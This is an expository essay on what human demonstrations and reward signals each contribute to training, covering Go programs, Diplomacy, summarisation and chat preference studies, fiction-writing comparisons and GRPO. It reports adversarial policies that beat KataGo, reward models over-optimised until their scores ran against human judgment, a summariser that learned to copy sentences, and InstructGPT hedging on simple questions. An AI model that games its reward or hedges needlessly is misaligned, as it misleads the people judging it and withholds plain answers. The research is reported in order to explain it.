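A game of Go produces a winner, so an unfamiliar move can be tested by its results in a way that the longer hospital summary can't. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround territory and capture the other's stones. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, who had won 18 international titles, by four games to one. DeepMind had trained AlphaGo first on human games and then on games against itself. It trained the successor, AlphaGo Zero, without human games, so comparing the two programs gives some idea of what the human examples contributed.

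### How a program can teach itself

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe the method. A single neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move, along with an estimate v of the result, from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win). The network starts with random settings, so at first both outputs are worthless. Training then repeats a cycle:

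1. Before each move, the program looks ahead with 1,600 simulations. Each simulation follows a line of play until it reaches a position the search hasn't examined yet, and the network evaluates that position.
2. The program plays a move, favouring the ones that most simulations passed through.
3. When the game ends, the rules give the result z, which is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser.
4. The network trains on the stored positions. Its move probabilities shift towards the share of simulations each move received, and its estimate v shifts towards z.
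5. The new network plays 400 games against the best one so far. If it wins more than 55% of them, it generates the next batch of games.

The search finds better moves than the network because simulations pile up on moves that turn out well. At each step, a simulation follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c · P · √N_total / (1 + N)

Q is the average evaluation so far after that move, P is the network's probability for it, and N is the number of simulations that have tried it. N_total is the number of simulations for all moves together, and c is a constant. The second term initially favours moves to which the network assigns a high probability, but this effect fades as simulations accumulate.

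Suppose only two moves are worth considering. The network gives the customary move a probability of 0.9 and an odd-looking one 0.1. The search finds that the customary move leads to an even game (Q = 0) and the odd one to an advantage (Q = 0.2). With c = 1, the odd move gets about 1,420 of the 1,600 simulations, or 89%. The network is then trained towards a probability of 0.89 for that move, up from 0.1, and the next search starts from the updated probabilities.

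Much of this is imitation, because step 4 trains the network's move choices with the same kind of loss as SFT, using the search's choices in place of the clerk's summaries. But here the demonstrator is the learner itself with time to look ahead, so it improves whenever the learner does. The results of the games correct errors that the network and the search share, at least in positions that come up in play.

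### Imitation against self-play

Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design to predict moves in human games from KGS, an online Go server. On a separate set of professional games, this network picked the professional's move 54.3% of the time, compared with 49.0% for the self-taught network after three days of training. But the self-taught player defeated the human-trained one within the first 24 hours of training. It also became better at predicting who would win those professional games, with a mean squared error of 0.177 against 0.207 for the human-trained network.

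This is the cleanest comparison of the two methods in Go, but the paper's results table labels the KGS training games as amateur. Self-play therefore beat an imitation of good amateurs, and an imitation of a top professional like Lee Sedol might have done better.

The match results are better known but harder to interpret. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol, but its network design had also changed. When Silver and colleagues trained the old and new designs on identical data, switching to a newer type of network added over 600 Elo points, and merging the separate networks for moves and evaluations added about 600 more. (A player with a 200-point lead wins about 75% of games.) Much of the 100–0 result may therefore have come from the new design rather than from training without human games.

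A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, then beat AlphaGo Master 89 games to 11. Master used the same learning algorithm and network design, but its training started from human games. It also used hand-designed inputs, so even this match doesn't fully isolate the effect of the human games.

Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, attribute the program's strength to its freedom from the limits of human knowledge. Master doesn't fit that explanation well, because it began with human examples and still beat leading professionals 60–0. Its later training rewarded winning, so starting from demonstrations didn't hold it to a human level. AlphaGo Zero's results do show that a program could reach superhuman strength without demonstrations.

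AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much of what the demonstrations would have taught it. It found five corner sequences that professionals commonly play, and later came to favor variations that nobody had known. Human beginners learn early about ladders, which are chases that can run across the board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in training.

AlphaGo Zero also relied heavily on looking ahead during play. After 40 days of training, its Elo rating was 5,185 with search but only 3,055 without it, and the lower rating was slightly below that of the AlphaGo version that had beaten the European champion in 2015. The search works because the rules of Go specify exactly which position follows each move, whereas a hospital has no such rules for simulating how a patient will respond to a text message.

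### What the human games supplied

In one case, the original AlphaGo's experts' examples worked better than a stronger player's. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, first trained a network on 30 million positions from human games. They then trained a copy further by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for beating earlier versions of itself. The copy won more than 80% of its games against the network that only imitated people.

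AlphaGo played better when the probabilities P that guide its search came from the weaker, human-trained network than when they came from the stronger one, trained by reinforcement learning. The paper's tentative explanation is that people consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one.

This would matter because the search formula delays trying moves that the network rates as unlikely. Suppose the favourite move appears to lead to an even game, and the search assumes the same of untried moves. If the favourite has probability 0.9, a move with probability 0.1 gets its first simulation after about ten others. If the probabilities are 0.999 and 0.001, it gets its first simulation after about a thousand. So when the network is confident in a mistaken move, the search has few simulations left in which to discover the mistake.

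AlphaGo's search also has to evaluate the positions it reaches. An evaluation network trained on games between copies of the stronger player did this better than one based on the human-trained player. AlphaGo therefore used the demonstrations to shortlist moves and relied more on self-play to choose between them.

AlphaGo Zero worked without the human shortlist, possibly because of how it trained. Its network learned to match how the search divided its simulations among moves, including the runners-up. It also mixed random noise into the move probabilities at the start of each search, so that any move might be tried. A team that trains only on wins and losses has neither safeguard, and may want to keep the experts' suggestions as candidates even after its system can beat the experts.

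### Positions that training rarely reached

KataGo is a freely available Go program that learned by self-play and is far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained adversaries solely to beat it. These adversaries played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could query its network while choosing their moves.

Wang and colleagues' first adversary beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules KataGo had trained on. Wang and colleagues prevented this by restricting when KataGo could pass, then trained another adversary.

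The second one gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. It won 97.3% of games against KataGo running 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which KataGo is already well beyond the best humans. At ten million simulations per move, it still won 72% of 50 games. For most of a losing game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and it often detected the danger only one move before the capture.

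The adversary plays Go badly enough that human amateurs beat it. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied its games and learned to use its strategy unaided. He won over 90% of his online games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He also beat it after giving it nine free stones at the start. A professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone.

An exact reward doesn't guarantee sound play in every position. The rules scored all of KataGo's training games correctly, but this could correct its play only in the positions those games reached. Self-play is poor at exposing mistakes elsewhere, because neither copy of the program can punish them.

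KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with such rings, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. This stopped the original adversary. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested that defence and two of their own against newly trained attackers.

| Defence | New attack | Defender's simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
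|---|---|---|---|
| Training from ring positions (KataGo, December 2023) | Luring KataGo into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Training from ring positions (KataGo, May 2024) | A larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | The final round's attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | A separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| A different kind of network, a vision transformer | A ring in a crowded position | 65,536 | 78% |

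The defences did increase the computing power that attacks required. The separately trained ring attack won only 4% of games when the defender used 4,096 simulations per move, but it had needed less than 5% of the computing power spent on training the defender. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing power, but that the attacker could usually find a variation. The variations look much alike to a human and are about equally easy to answer.

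They tried the vision transformer because KataGo's developer suspected that the program's convolutional network, which combines information from small patches of the board, evaluated large rings badly. The transformer failed too, so they suggest that self-play itself is a likely remaining cause.

KataGo's record suggests that a professional who disagrees with it about an ordinary position is probably wrong. But in a strange position, especially one an opponent has worked to create, an amateur who says the ring is in danger may well be right, and KataGo's 99% confidence is no reason to dismiss the warning. Playing on from that position can settle the disagreement, provided the other side knows how to attack the ring, which a second copy of KataGo might never try to do.

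### When the other players are partners

Human examples are also dispensable in Go because it is a two-player zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. In any such game, each player has a strategy that guarantees the best result available against the most damaging possible reply. In a balanced game, a player using this strategy won't lose on average against any opponent, and so doesn't need to know how people play.

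Given enough time and memory, well-designed self-play converges on a strategy that no opponent can exploit. KataGo beats every human who plays normally, but its losses show how far a real program can still be from that ideal.

The guarantee doesn't hold for games with partners, even in theory. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road are safe if both keep left or both keep right. A program that practises with a copy of itself will settle on one side, and either choice gives it a perfect record. If it settles on the right in a country where everyone keeps left, it crashes every time. More practice with its copy won't help, because the mistake never shows up in its score.

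*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives language as the clearest example, since a program that invented its own signals through self-play would almost certainly not arrive at English. The same difficulty arises on a smaller scale in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and share a limited supply of hints. A hint's meaning depends partly on convention, and programs trained purely by self-play have done badly with human partners.

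In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and they all move at once. In the no-press version they can't exchange messages, but they can still order their units to support another player's attack. The game is zero-sum overall, but two players can gain together at the others' expense, so the two-player guarantee doesn't apply.

DORA, a program trained without human data, reached superhuman strength in a two-player version of Diplomacy. In the full game, which has more players, it did very well with copies of itself but poorly with anyone else. The rules scored its training games exactly in both versions, but in the full game those scores measured success among copies rather than success among people, which was the goal.

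### Rewarding a program for staying recognisable

Human games are useful here as evidence about what the other players will do. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, built that evidence into the search with a rule they call piKL. They first train a policy τ to imitate human players. When the program chooses a move, it looks for the policy π that maximises

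expected value − λ · KL(π ‖ τ)

This has the same form as the penalty used for language models, with λ in place of β, but here it applies while the program is choosing a move. The same overtaking condition therefore applies. If people play one move six times as often as another, the rarer move overtakes it only if its expected value is higher by more than λ × log 6. When values are shares of the final score, that is about 18 percentage points at λ = 0.1 and less than a fifth of a point at λ = 0.001. An average player scores about 14%, so at λ = 0.1 the program departs from common human moves mostly when they are serious blunders.

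In no-press Diplomacy, Jacob and colleagues tested each setting of λ against six copies of the imitation policy and measured how often the program's top-ranked orders matched those of real players. At λ = 0.1, piKL predicted players' orders about as well as the imitation policy did and scored 1.4 times as much. At λ = 0.001, which puts only a small penalty on departing from human play, it scored about 5% more than search with no penalty and also predicted players' orders better.

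That gain was modest. In a mixed pool of eight programs, piKL at λ = 0.001 averaged 32.9%, and a similar program without the penalty averaged 31.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Pure imitation averaged 7.9%.

Jacob and colleagues combined an imitation network with ordinary tree search in chess and Go. On professional Go games, the imitation network alone predicted 57.8% of moves, and adding search raised this to 58.5%. In chess, the gain was larger for stronger players. Experts look ahead, and a network that only copies their moves doesn't fully reproduce that. Some departures from an imitation model therefore bring a system closer to the experts. Concluding that a reward has overruled an expert requires checking what the expert would actually have done, because the SFT model may be a poor copy.

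(The same work supports the earlier point about averaging. Chess networks trained on weaker players seem to play better than those players, but networks trained on stronger players fall short of them.)

### Diplodocus against 62 people

Bakhtin and colleagues extended piKL into a full self-play method and called the resulting program Diplodocus. During training, it models players as varying in how closely they follow human habits by drawing a different λ for each. It generally uses a very low λ for its own moves, so it searches for the strongest reply to players it models as humanlike.

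Two versions of Diplodocus and two comparison programs each played 50 games in a 200-game tournament with 62 human players, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one program, all anonymous. The people knew that one player was a program but not which one, and the organisers paid them by the hour to reduce the temptation to collude.

| Program | Use of human games | Average score | Rank by Elo among 43 regular players |
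|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Stronger pull towards human play during training | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Weaker pull for some of the simulated players | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Trained to beat a fixed imitation of people | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | None | 13% | 32 |

The scores have standard errors of three or four points, so the gap between Diplodocus and DORA is convincing, but the gaps among the top three programs are not. Bakhtin and colleagues say the results don't prove Diplodocus better than the best humans. A contractor also ended some of the first 80 or so games too early. Three expert players then reviewed the games without knowing which program was which. All three picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest and named one as the program they would most like to work with.

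Another of their experiments followed the usual order of training, with demonstrations first and reward second. They started a DORA-like program from human games, then let it train by self-play without any pull back towards human play. It drifted away from human play, and its average score in a pool of programs was 15%, against 13% for DORA and 28% to 29% for the two versions of Diplodocus. Starting from human games had helped only a little, and most of the benefit came from continuing to use them.

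In this respect, the hospital is more like Diplomacy than Go. If patients have learned to expect the date first in a text, a summary that puts it elsewhere has to overcome that habit, however well the new order might work for a first-time reader.

### What professionals took from the machines

Go players can also study a departure from expert play and decide whether to adopt it. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They scored each move by comparing its estimated chance of winning with that of KataGo's preferred move. The quality of professional moves changed relatively little for 66 years, then rose markedly after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of superhuman programs in 2017.

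Professionals also began leaving known sequences earlier in their games. Before AlphaGo, new moves scored an average of 0.61 points lower than familiar ones on the study's quality index. Afterwards, they scored only about 0.09 points lower.

Memorising the programs' moves can't account for all of the players' improvement. Shin and colleagues found that the 60% or so of moves that differed from KataGo's choice had improved too. Players also got better at replying to opponents who had just left the program's preferred line, and at moves 21 to 50, by which point almost every game has reached a position nobody has seen before. However, the study uses KataGo to judge the moves, so some of the measured improvement could reflect a shift towards moves that KataGo rates highly, and it has no comparison group of professionals who never saw the programs.

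A longer record makes the timing less clear. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly the unsettled areas of the board depend on each other in professional games from 1980 to 2026. This "tension" was steady until it began rising around 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and then settled above its pre-2008 level. Cerioli and colleagues link the early rise to the first programs that used tree search. Those programs still played at amateur level, so it isn't obvious what professionals would have learned from them, and part of the change may have had other causes.

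Beginners' games have the most tension, so greater tension doesn't mean better play. Professionals now accept more complicated positions, but their error rate in close games climbs steadily through the late middlegame as the fights accumulate. Strong programs seem to keep their error rate low throughout. A move that is right for a program that will handle the complications can therefore be wrong for a professional who has to play the next fifty moves without the program's help.

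## Summaries, chat and fiction, where people's preferences decide

A summary has no final score, so people have to judge whether it is good. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues tested how much such judgments could improve a model beyond the examples it had learned from, and much later work followed their design. They started with about 3 million Reddit posts that included their writers' own summaries and kept 123,169, all with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. They trained some models only to imitate those summaries and trained others further with a reward model. Paid labellers then compared each model's summaries with the posters' own.

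Labellers preferred summaries from a preference-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to the posters' own summaries 61% of the time. For an imitation-only model ten times larger, the figure was 43%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the small model would therefore win about 67% of direct comparisons with the large one.

Some of that margin came from length. The preference-trained models wrote summaries near the top of the allowed range, and a longer summary can include more information. Stiennon and colleagues corrected for this with a formula that predicts labellers' choices from which model wrote each summary and the log of the ratio of the two lengths. Setting that log to zero gives the expected win rate at equal length. The correction lowered the preference-trained models' win rates by about 5 points, but one with 6.7 billion parameters still won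 about 65% of the time. Length explained about a third of its lead over an imitation-only model of the same size.

### Whom the summaries beat

The summaries that lost these comparisons were written by ordinary Reddit users, not expert summarisers. The users had written for readers who could see the whole post, while the labellers judged how well a summary would serve someone who could see only the summary.

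A similar mismatch turned up in a collection of news articles, where labellers preferred an article's first three sentences to the human-written summary. Stiennon and colleagues went through 143 of these comparisons and found 20 with a strong preference for the opening sentences. In 13 of the 20, the human summary left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information that wasn't in the article. The human summaries were highlights from news websites, which editors often write for someone who has already seen the headline. Before deciding that a learned reward is a better guide than expert demonstrations, a team should check that the experts were doing the same task.

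The comparisons also took thousands of hours of paid, supervised work, while the demonstrations came free from Reddit. Stiennon and colleagues say that a fair test would have needed labellers to spend a similar amount of time writing good summaries, which the team couldn't afford. Their result shows that careful judgments beat casually written examples, but carefully written examples might have done as well.

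The experiment does give a reason to distrust resemblance to the examples as a measure of quality. When labellers compared two summaries from preference-trained models, the probability that an imitation-only model assigned to each summary predicted their choice no better than chance. The reward model predicted 62% of choices correctly. ROUGE, which scores overlap with the human-written summary, matched labellers' choices about 57% of the time on summaries from imitation-only models and about 50% on those from preference-trained ones. The expert's head start in the overtaking condition is the same kind of probability as the imitation-only model's, so it may be a poor guide to which of two good summaries is better.

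Stiennon and colleagues also tested the effect of optimising more strongly against a reward model. They used an earlier reward model to train policies with different KL penalties, then asked labellers to compare the resulting summaries with the posters' own. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With stronger optimisation, the reward model's scores kept rising but labellers liked the summaries less, until the scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' choices.

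Small changes in β had a large effect on the policy. With the same reward model and starting point, the policy's KL divergence from the SFT model was 3.8 at β = 0.1 and 19 at β = 0.05. The policies used for the main results had final divergences of 14 to 18, while one of the over-optimised policies reached 250.

### Labellers who liked copying

A year earlier, much the same team got a less welcome result in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019). They collected up to 60,000 judgments for each of two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and summarising news articles. Labellers preferred the trained model's summaries to the human-written ones for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles.

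Those margins are far larger than the later 61%, but the model had mostly learned to copy. It copied whole sentences from the text 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news. Labellers preferred the first three sentences of the text to the human summaries even more often, 97% and 89% of the time.

The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but didn't mention copying. Ziegler and colleagues point out that it is very easy to check whether a sentence appears in the original, so labellers who mainly did that could work quickly. They conclude that the labellers were evaluating a different notion of quality from the one the model was meant to learn.

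The labellers had some reason to prefer the copying model. Ziegler and colleagues checked summaries of 30 Reddit posts themselves and found that 26 of the copying model's summaries were accurate, compared with 8 of the imitation-only model's. A hospital summary that copies "Your appointment has moved to 14 May at 9.30" is better than an elegant paraphrase with the wrong date. But the 96% figure is not evidence that the model had learned to summarise better than people.

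Stiennon and colleagues changed how they collected judgments. In the 2019 study, judgments arrived while the model trained, so some of a poor labeller's work might already have shaped the reward by the time anyone noticed. For the new study, the researchers collected judgments in large batches and retrained between them. They did many comparisons themselves and discussed their disagreements before writing detailed instructions. New labellers went through paid training that showed them which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Only those who were quick enough and agreed with the researchers often enough stayed on.

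Labellers also had to write down what they thought each summary meant before they saw the post, which exposed ambiguities they would otherwise have missed. Between 10% and 20% of each labeller's comparisons came from a shared pool, so the researchers could measure disagreement and give feedback. They paid labellers by the hour rather than per comparison, and dismissed the weakest performers.

The agreement rates for Reddit summaries look very different in the two studies, partly because labellers chose among four summaries in the first and between two in the second.

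| How often two people chose the same summary | Ziegler and colleagues, four options | Stiennon and colleagues, two options |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% | 50% |
| Labeller and researcher | 38% | 77% |
| Two labellers | 46% | 72% |
| Two researchers | 61% | 73% |

A rough way to compare the columns is by how much of the distance from guessing to complete agreement each pair covered. Two researchers covered about 48% of it in the first study and 46% in the second, so the task seems to have been about equally contentious in both. A labeller and a researcher covered 17% in the first study and 54% in the second. The summaries also differed between the studies, and the 72% comes from a broader set than the 77%. In 2019, labellers also agreed with each other somewhat more than with the researchers. The gap isn't large given the margins of error, but a shared shortcut would produce such a gap.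 A team that measures only agreement among its labellers could mistake such a shortcut for reliability.

Better labelling may not explain all of the improvement. Ziegler and colleagues trained their copying model directly with rewards, without first training it on human-written summaries. When they started from a model trained to imitate such summaries, whole-sentence copying fell to 6% for Reddit and 30% for news. Stiennon and colleagues always started from an imitation-trained model, so the demonstrations may have prevented some of the copying before the new labellers judged anything.

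Because the labellers were trained to agree with the researchers, their 77% agreement rate also shows only that they had learned the researchers' standard. Stiennon and colleagues are open about this and define a good summary as one that is good by their own judgment. In effect, a few researchers' view of what makes a good summary, applied by hired labellers, overruled that of the Reddit posters.

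A hospital could use the same process in the clerks' favour. If a clerk did the first hundred comparisons and helped write the instructions, she could tell the judges about locked phones. The reward would then reflect the rule against naming the clinic as well as everyone's taste in apologies.

### From summaries to chat

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method from summaries to whatever OpenAI's customers typed into a test page. The same team of about 40 contractors wrote example replies for SFT and ranked models' replies for the reward model. This makes the comparison of demonstrations with preferences fairer than the one with Reddit posters, but it was still uneven, because there were about 13,000 prompts for demonstrations and 33,000 for rankings.

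Labellers preferred replies from the resulting model, InstructGPT, to the SFT model's about 73% of the time. The better-known figure of 85% comes from a comparison with GPT-3, which had neither kind of training.

The SFT model had also benefited from the preferences. Its predictions of demonstrations it hadn't seen, the usual measure of overfitting, began to get worse after one pass through the training examples. Ouyang and colleagues still trained it for 16 passes because people preferred the later versions, and they used the reward model to choose the final one.

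Training on the reward alone made the model worse than GPT-3 at several other tasks, including answering questions about a passage, choosing a sensible ending for a story and translating French into English. When Ouyang and colleagues raised β, the reward fell a good deal and the question-answering scores did not fully recover. Mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the reinforcement learning worked better and left labellers about as satisfied, though the model still did worse than GPT-3 at translation and on both question-answering tests.

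This probably happened because the KL penalty measures change only on the prompts used in reinforcement learning. Customers' requests rarely required those other skills, so the penalty did little to protect them. A team that relies on β to preserve what the experts taught should test those skills directly.

InstructGPT also learned to hedge on simple questions. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed the factors involved. An expert writing a demonstration would probably have just said that the pumpkin gets smashed. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that they unintentionally encouraged the hedging by telling labellers to reward humility about uncertain facts.

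### Recognising better writing than you can produce

*Llama 2*, a 2023 report on Meta's chat models, makes the most direct case for relying on people's preferences rather than their demonstrations. Meta's researchers stopped collecting demonstrations at 27,540. They had checked 180 examples by hand and found that the model fine-tuned on demonstrations often wrote replies as good as the annotators', so they shifted more of the annotators' effort to comparing replies and collected over a million comparisons.

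*Llama 2* (2023) argues that annotators vary widely as writers and that SFT copies the bad replies along with the good, so the best annotators' skill limits what the model can do. It argues that comparing two replies depends less on the annotator's own ability, just as most people can appreciate a painting even though they can't paint well.

The claim of a cap is too strong, since a model that makes the choice most common among many writers can do better than each of them. The other half of the argument depends on how reliably people can tell two good replies apart, and the report's figures suggest this is hard. Annotators recorded how much better they found their preferred reply, and Meta then checked how often its helpfulness reward model picked the same one.

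| Annotator's verdict on the preferred reply | How often the reward model agreed |
|---|---|
| Significantly better | 81% |
| Better | 68% |
| Slightly better | 61% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 55% |

Annotators also agreed with each other less on close pairs. Meta's researchers say that accuracy on clear differences matters most for improving the model, which is reasonable early in training, when many replies are bad. But once both the expert's reply and the alternative are good, the comparison falls in the lower rows, where the reward model is only slightly more accurate than chance. At a low β, reinforcement learning will still train the model to choose the reply with the slightly higher score almost every time.

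Meta did use the annotators' verdicts to address a weakness of the Bradley-Terry model, which treats how often people prefer a reply as how much better it is. For each comparison, the usual training loss is −log σ(r_c − r_r), where r_c is the chosen reply's score and r_r the rejected one's. Meta changed it to

−log σ(r_c − r_r − m)

with a larger margin m when the annotator reported a stronger preference. The reward model then has to separate the scores further to achieve the same loss. This improved the helpfulness model's accuracy, especially on pairs that were easy to tell apart, but it can't create information about the close ones.

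Llama 2 also lost skills unintentionally. Its third preference-trained version was worse than earlier ones at writing rhyming poems. Each version had learned only from the previous version's best replies, as scored by the reward model, and these examples no longer preserved the skill. Meta began including the best replies from all earlier versions and reports that this fixed the problem, but gives no figures.

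### Trained writers and other readers

People who label chat replies rarely have special training in writing. For fiction, researchers can recruit people who do. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, recruited 28 such writers, nearly all from leading American master's programmes in creative writing. The writers produced passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang and Margaret Atwood. For each passage, they received 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the style and an outline of what should happen. They earned $75 a passage and had no time limit.

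GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all from 2024, were given the same instructions. Readers then compared a human passage with a model's without knowing which was which. Some readers were the writers themselves, who never judged their own work, and the others were college graduates recruited online.

For a further test, the researchers bought the complete works of 30 living authors and cut them into short passages. GPT-4o wrote a description of each passage, and the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to turn the descriptions back into the author's prose. This is SFT with the author's own books as the demonstrations.

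*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports its results by majority vote, with three experts and five general readers for each pair.

| Share of pairs the model won | Expert readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted models, writing quality | 17% | 56% |
| Prompted models, closeness to the author's style | 28% | 47% |
| Fine-tuned models, writing quality | 62% | 69% |
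| Fine-tuned models, closeness to the author's style | 81% | 80% |

The experts preferred the quality of human writing in 82.7% of comparisons with prompted models, while general readers had no clear preference. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the model's writing. Here the gain came from more imitation, using much better examples than Reddit posters had supplied.

The two papers appear to share the same passages and expert judgments, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation of each other. A revised version of the 2025 paper has a panel of 516 general readers, compared with 131 in the 2026 paper. With more judgments, a modest preference for the prompted models' writing quality did emerge: these readers chose the models' writing 50% to 62% of the time, depending on the model.

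Chakrabarty and colleagues report many of their results as odds ratios, which can sound larger than they are. For fine-tuned passages, the odds ratio on quality was 5.42 among general readers and 1.87 among experts. These correspond to choosing the model's passage about 70% and 58% of the time. The ratio divides the odds of choosing the model's passage by the odds of choosing the human one, so it is the square of the ordinary odds. (At 70%, the ordinary odds are about 2.33 to 1, and 2.33 squared is about 5.4.)

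The fine-tuned models were compared with human imitators, not with the authors they imitated. The human imitators had 20 sample passages to work from, while each model had trained on the author's complete works. The researchers left the authors' original passages out of the quality comparison because readers might have recognised them or found them online. Each fine-tuned model wrote only one passage, which was compared with three human ones, so the whole result depends on 30 passages.

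The prompted passages contained telltale clichés, and fine-tuning largely removed the signs of machine writing. A detection program flagged 97% of the prompted passages as machine-written and only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Preference training may have caused the clichés, but the study can't establish this because it didn't vary preference training. The prompted models had presumably all been through it, and so had GPT-4o before it was fine-tuned on the authors' books. A test would need two copies of one model, one with SFT alone and one with preference training added, both writing from the same prompts for the same readers.

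### Whose preference the reward should learn

When explaining their choices, general readers tended to praise writing that flowed well and was easy to follow. Experts wrote longer explanations, quoted particular lines and discussed the narrator's voice or how an image worked. One general reader complained that the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace were unbearably long, although Wallace is known for long sentences.

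Experts also agreed with each other more. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, they scored 0.41 on the quality of the prompted passages and 0.67 on the fine-tuned ones. General readers never scored above 0.26 on quality or style in either panel. Experts could agree and still be wrong, because people who attended similar writing programmes may have learned similar tastes. But the low agreement among general readers is a problem when training a reward model on their choices. If readers want different things, the model will mostly learn the preferences they share, such as for text that is easy to follow, and at a low β the policy will optimise for little else.

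Some experts doubted their choices afterwards. Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the writers and showed them cases where they had preferred a machine's passage. One said she had been reading mainly for readability and worried that she had picked the easier passage over the more unusual one. Her preference was real, but it wasn't the standard she wanted to apply. A reward model trained on her choices would still learn that preference, because the training data wouldn't include her later doubts.

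Experts don't always prefer human writing. Miletić and Falk (2026), in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, asked 20 specialists in language technology to compare passages from research papers in their own field with versions that GPT-3.5 had polished. Overall, the specialists rated the polished versions clearer and more exciting, though they expressed negative views of language models in their comments. Clarity is a good reason to accept an edit to a paper's introduction if the edit hasn't changed what the paper claims, but clarity ratings can't show whether it has.

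For a publisher selling to the public, general readers' choices are direct evidence of what people enjoy in a 450-word passage, but weaker evidence of whether anyone would finish the novel. For a writing course that wants to develop unusual voices, the experts' choices matter more, ideally those they make after they have had time to think about what they were rewarding.

### What to record about a preference result

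A win rate means little unless the team reports who the judges were and how it chose them. Stiennon and colleagues kept labellers who agreed with the researchers, and Ouyang and colleagues screened theirs partly for how well they spotted sensitive content. Both practices are sensible, but they influence what the reward model learns. The team should also report what the judges knew about the task, because a "paid contractor" could be someone who has summarised hospital letters for ten years or someone who has never seen one.

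The time labellers have for each comparison also matters, though it is easy to overlook. Stiennon and colleagues' labellers spent "thousands" of hours on 64,832 comparisons, which would be just under two minutes each for 2,000 hours, or about five and a half for 6,000. Either is enough for a short Reddit post but not for a legal brief. Hurried labellers look for things they can check quickly, as the 2019 labellers did with copying, and are less likely to notice flattery or a persuasive wrong answer.

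The losing text matters as much as the judge, so the note should state who wrote it, whether that person was doing the same task, and how much time and material they had. It should also give the lengths of both texts and state whether the percentage is of individual judgments or majority votes, because a majority vote exaggerates the preference when most judges lean the same way. If each judge independently prefers the longer hospital summary with probability 62%, a panel of three will choose it about 68% of the time.

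Suppose the 62% came from office staff who had never worked on the appointments desk. They read on laptops, spent a minute on each pair, and compared the longer summary with ones that clerks had typed during a busy shift. Their choices would be fair evidence that people like having the apology and the phone number, but no evidence about whether to name the clinic. The hospital would have a much better reason to change how it writes to patients if experienced clerks, given ten minutes a pair, also chose the longer version over a colleague's best effort 62% of the time.

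## Mathematics and code, where a program checks the answer

When a program can check an answer, a team doesn't have to recruit judges or worry about how long they spent on each pair of answers. For example, if the question is how many days there are from 14 May to 2 June, the program accepts only 19. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on checks like this one, so it needs questions and a verifier but no demonstrations or human comparisons.

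### Learning from a group of attempts

A common algorithm for RLVR is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network to estimate how well the model should expect to do on each question. GRPO drops that network and compares each answer with the model's other answers to the same question:

1. The model writes several answers to one question.
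2. The verifier scores each answer, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.
3. Each answer receives an "advantage", which is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
4. Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others, with a cap on how much one update can change.

Suppose the model answers the question about dates four times, with 19, 18, 20 and 18. The scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The right answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.43, or about 1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58.

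| Passes among four answers | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
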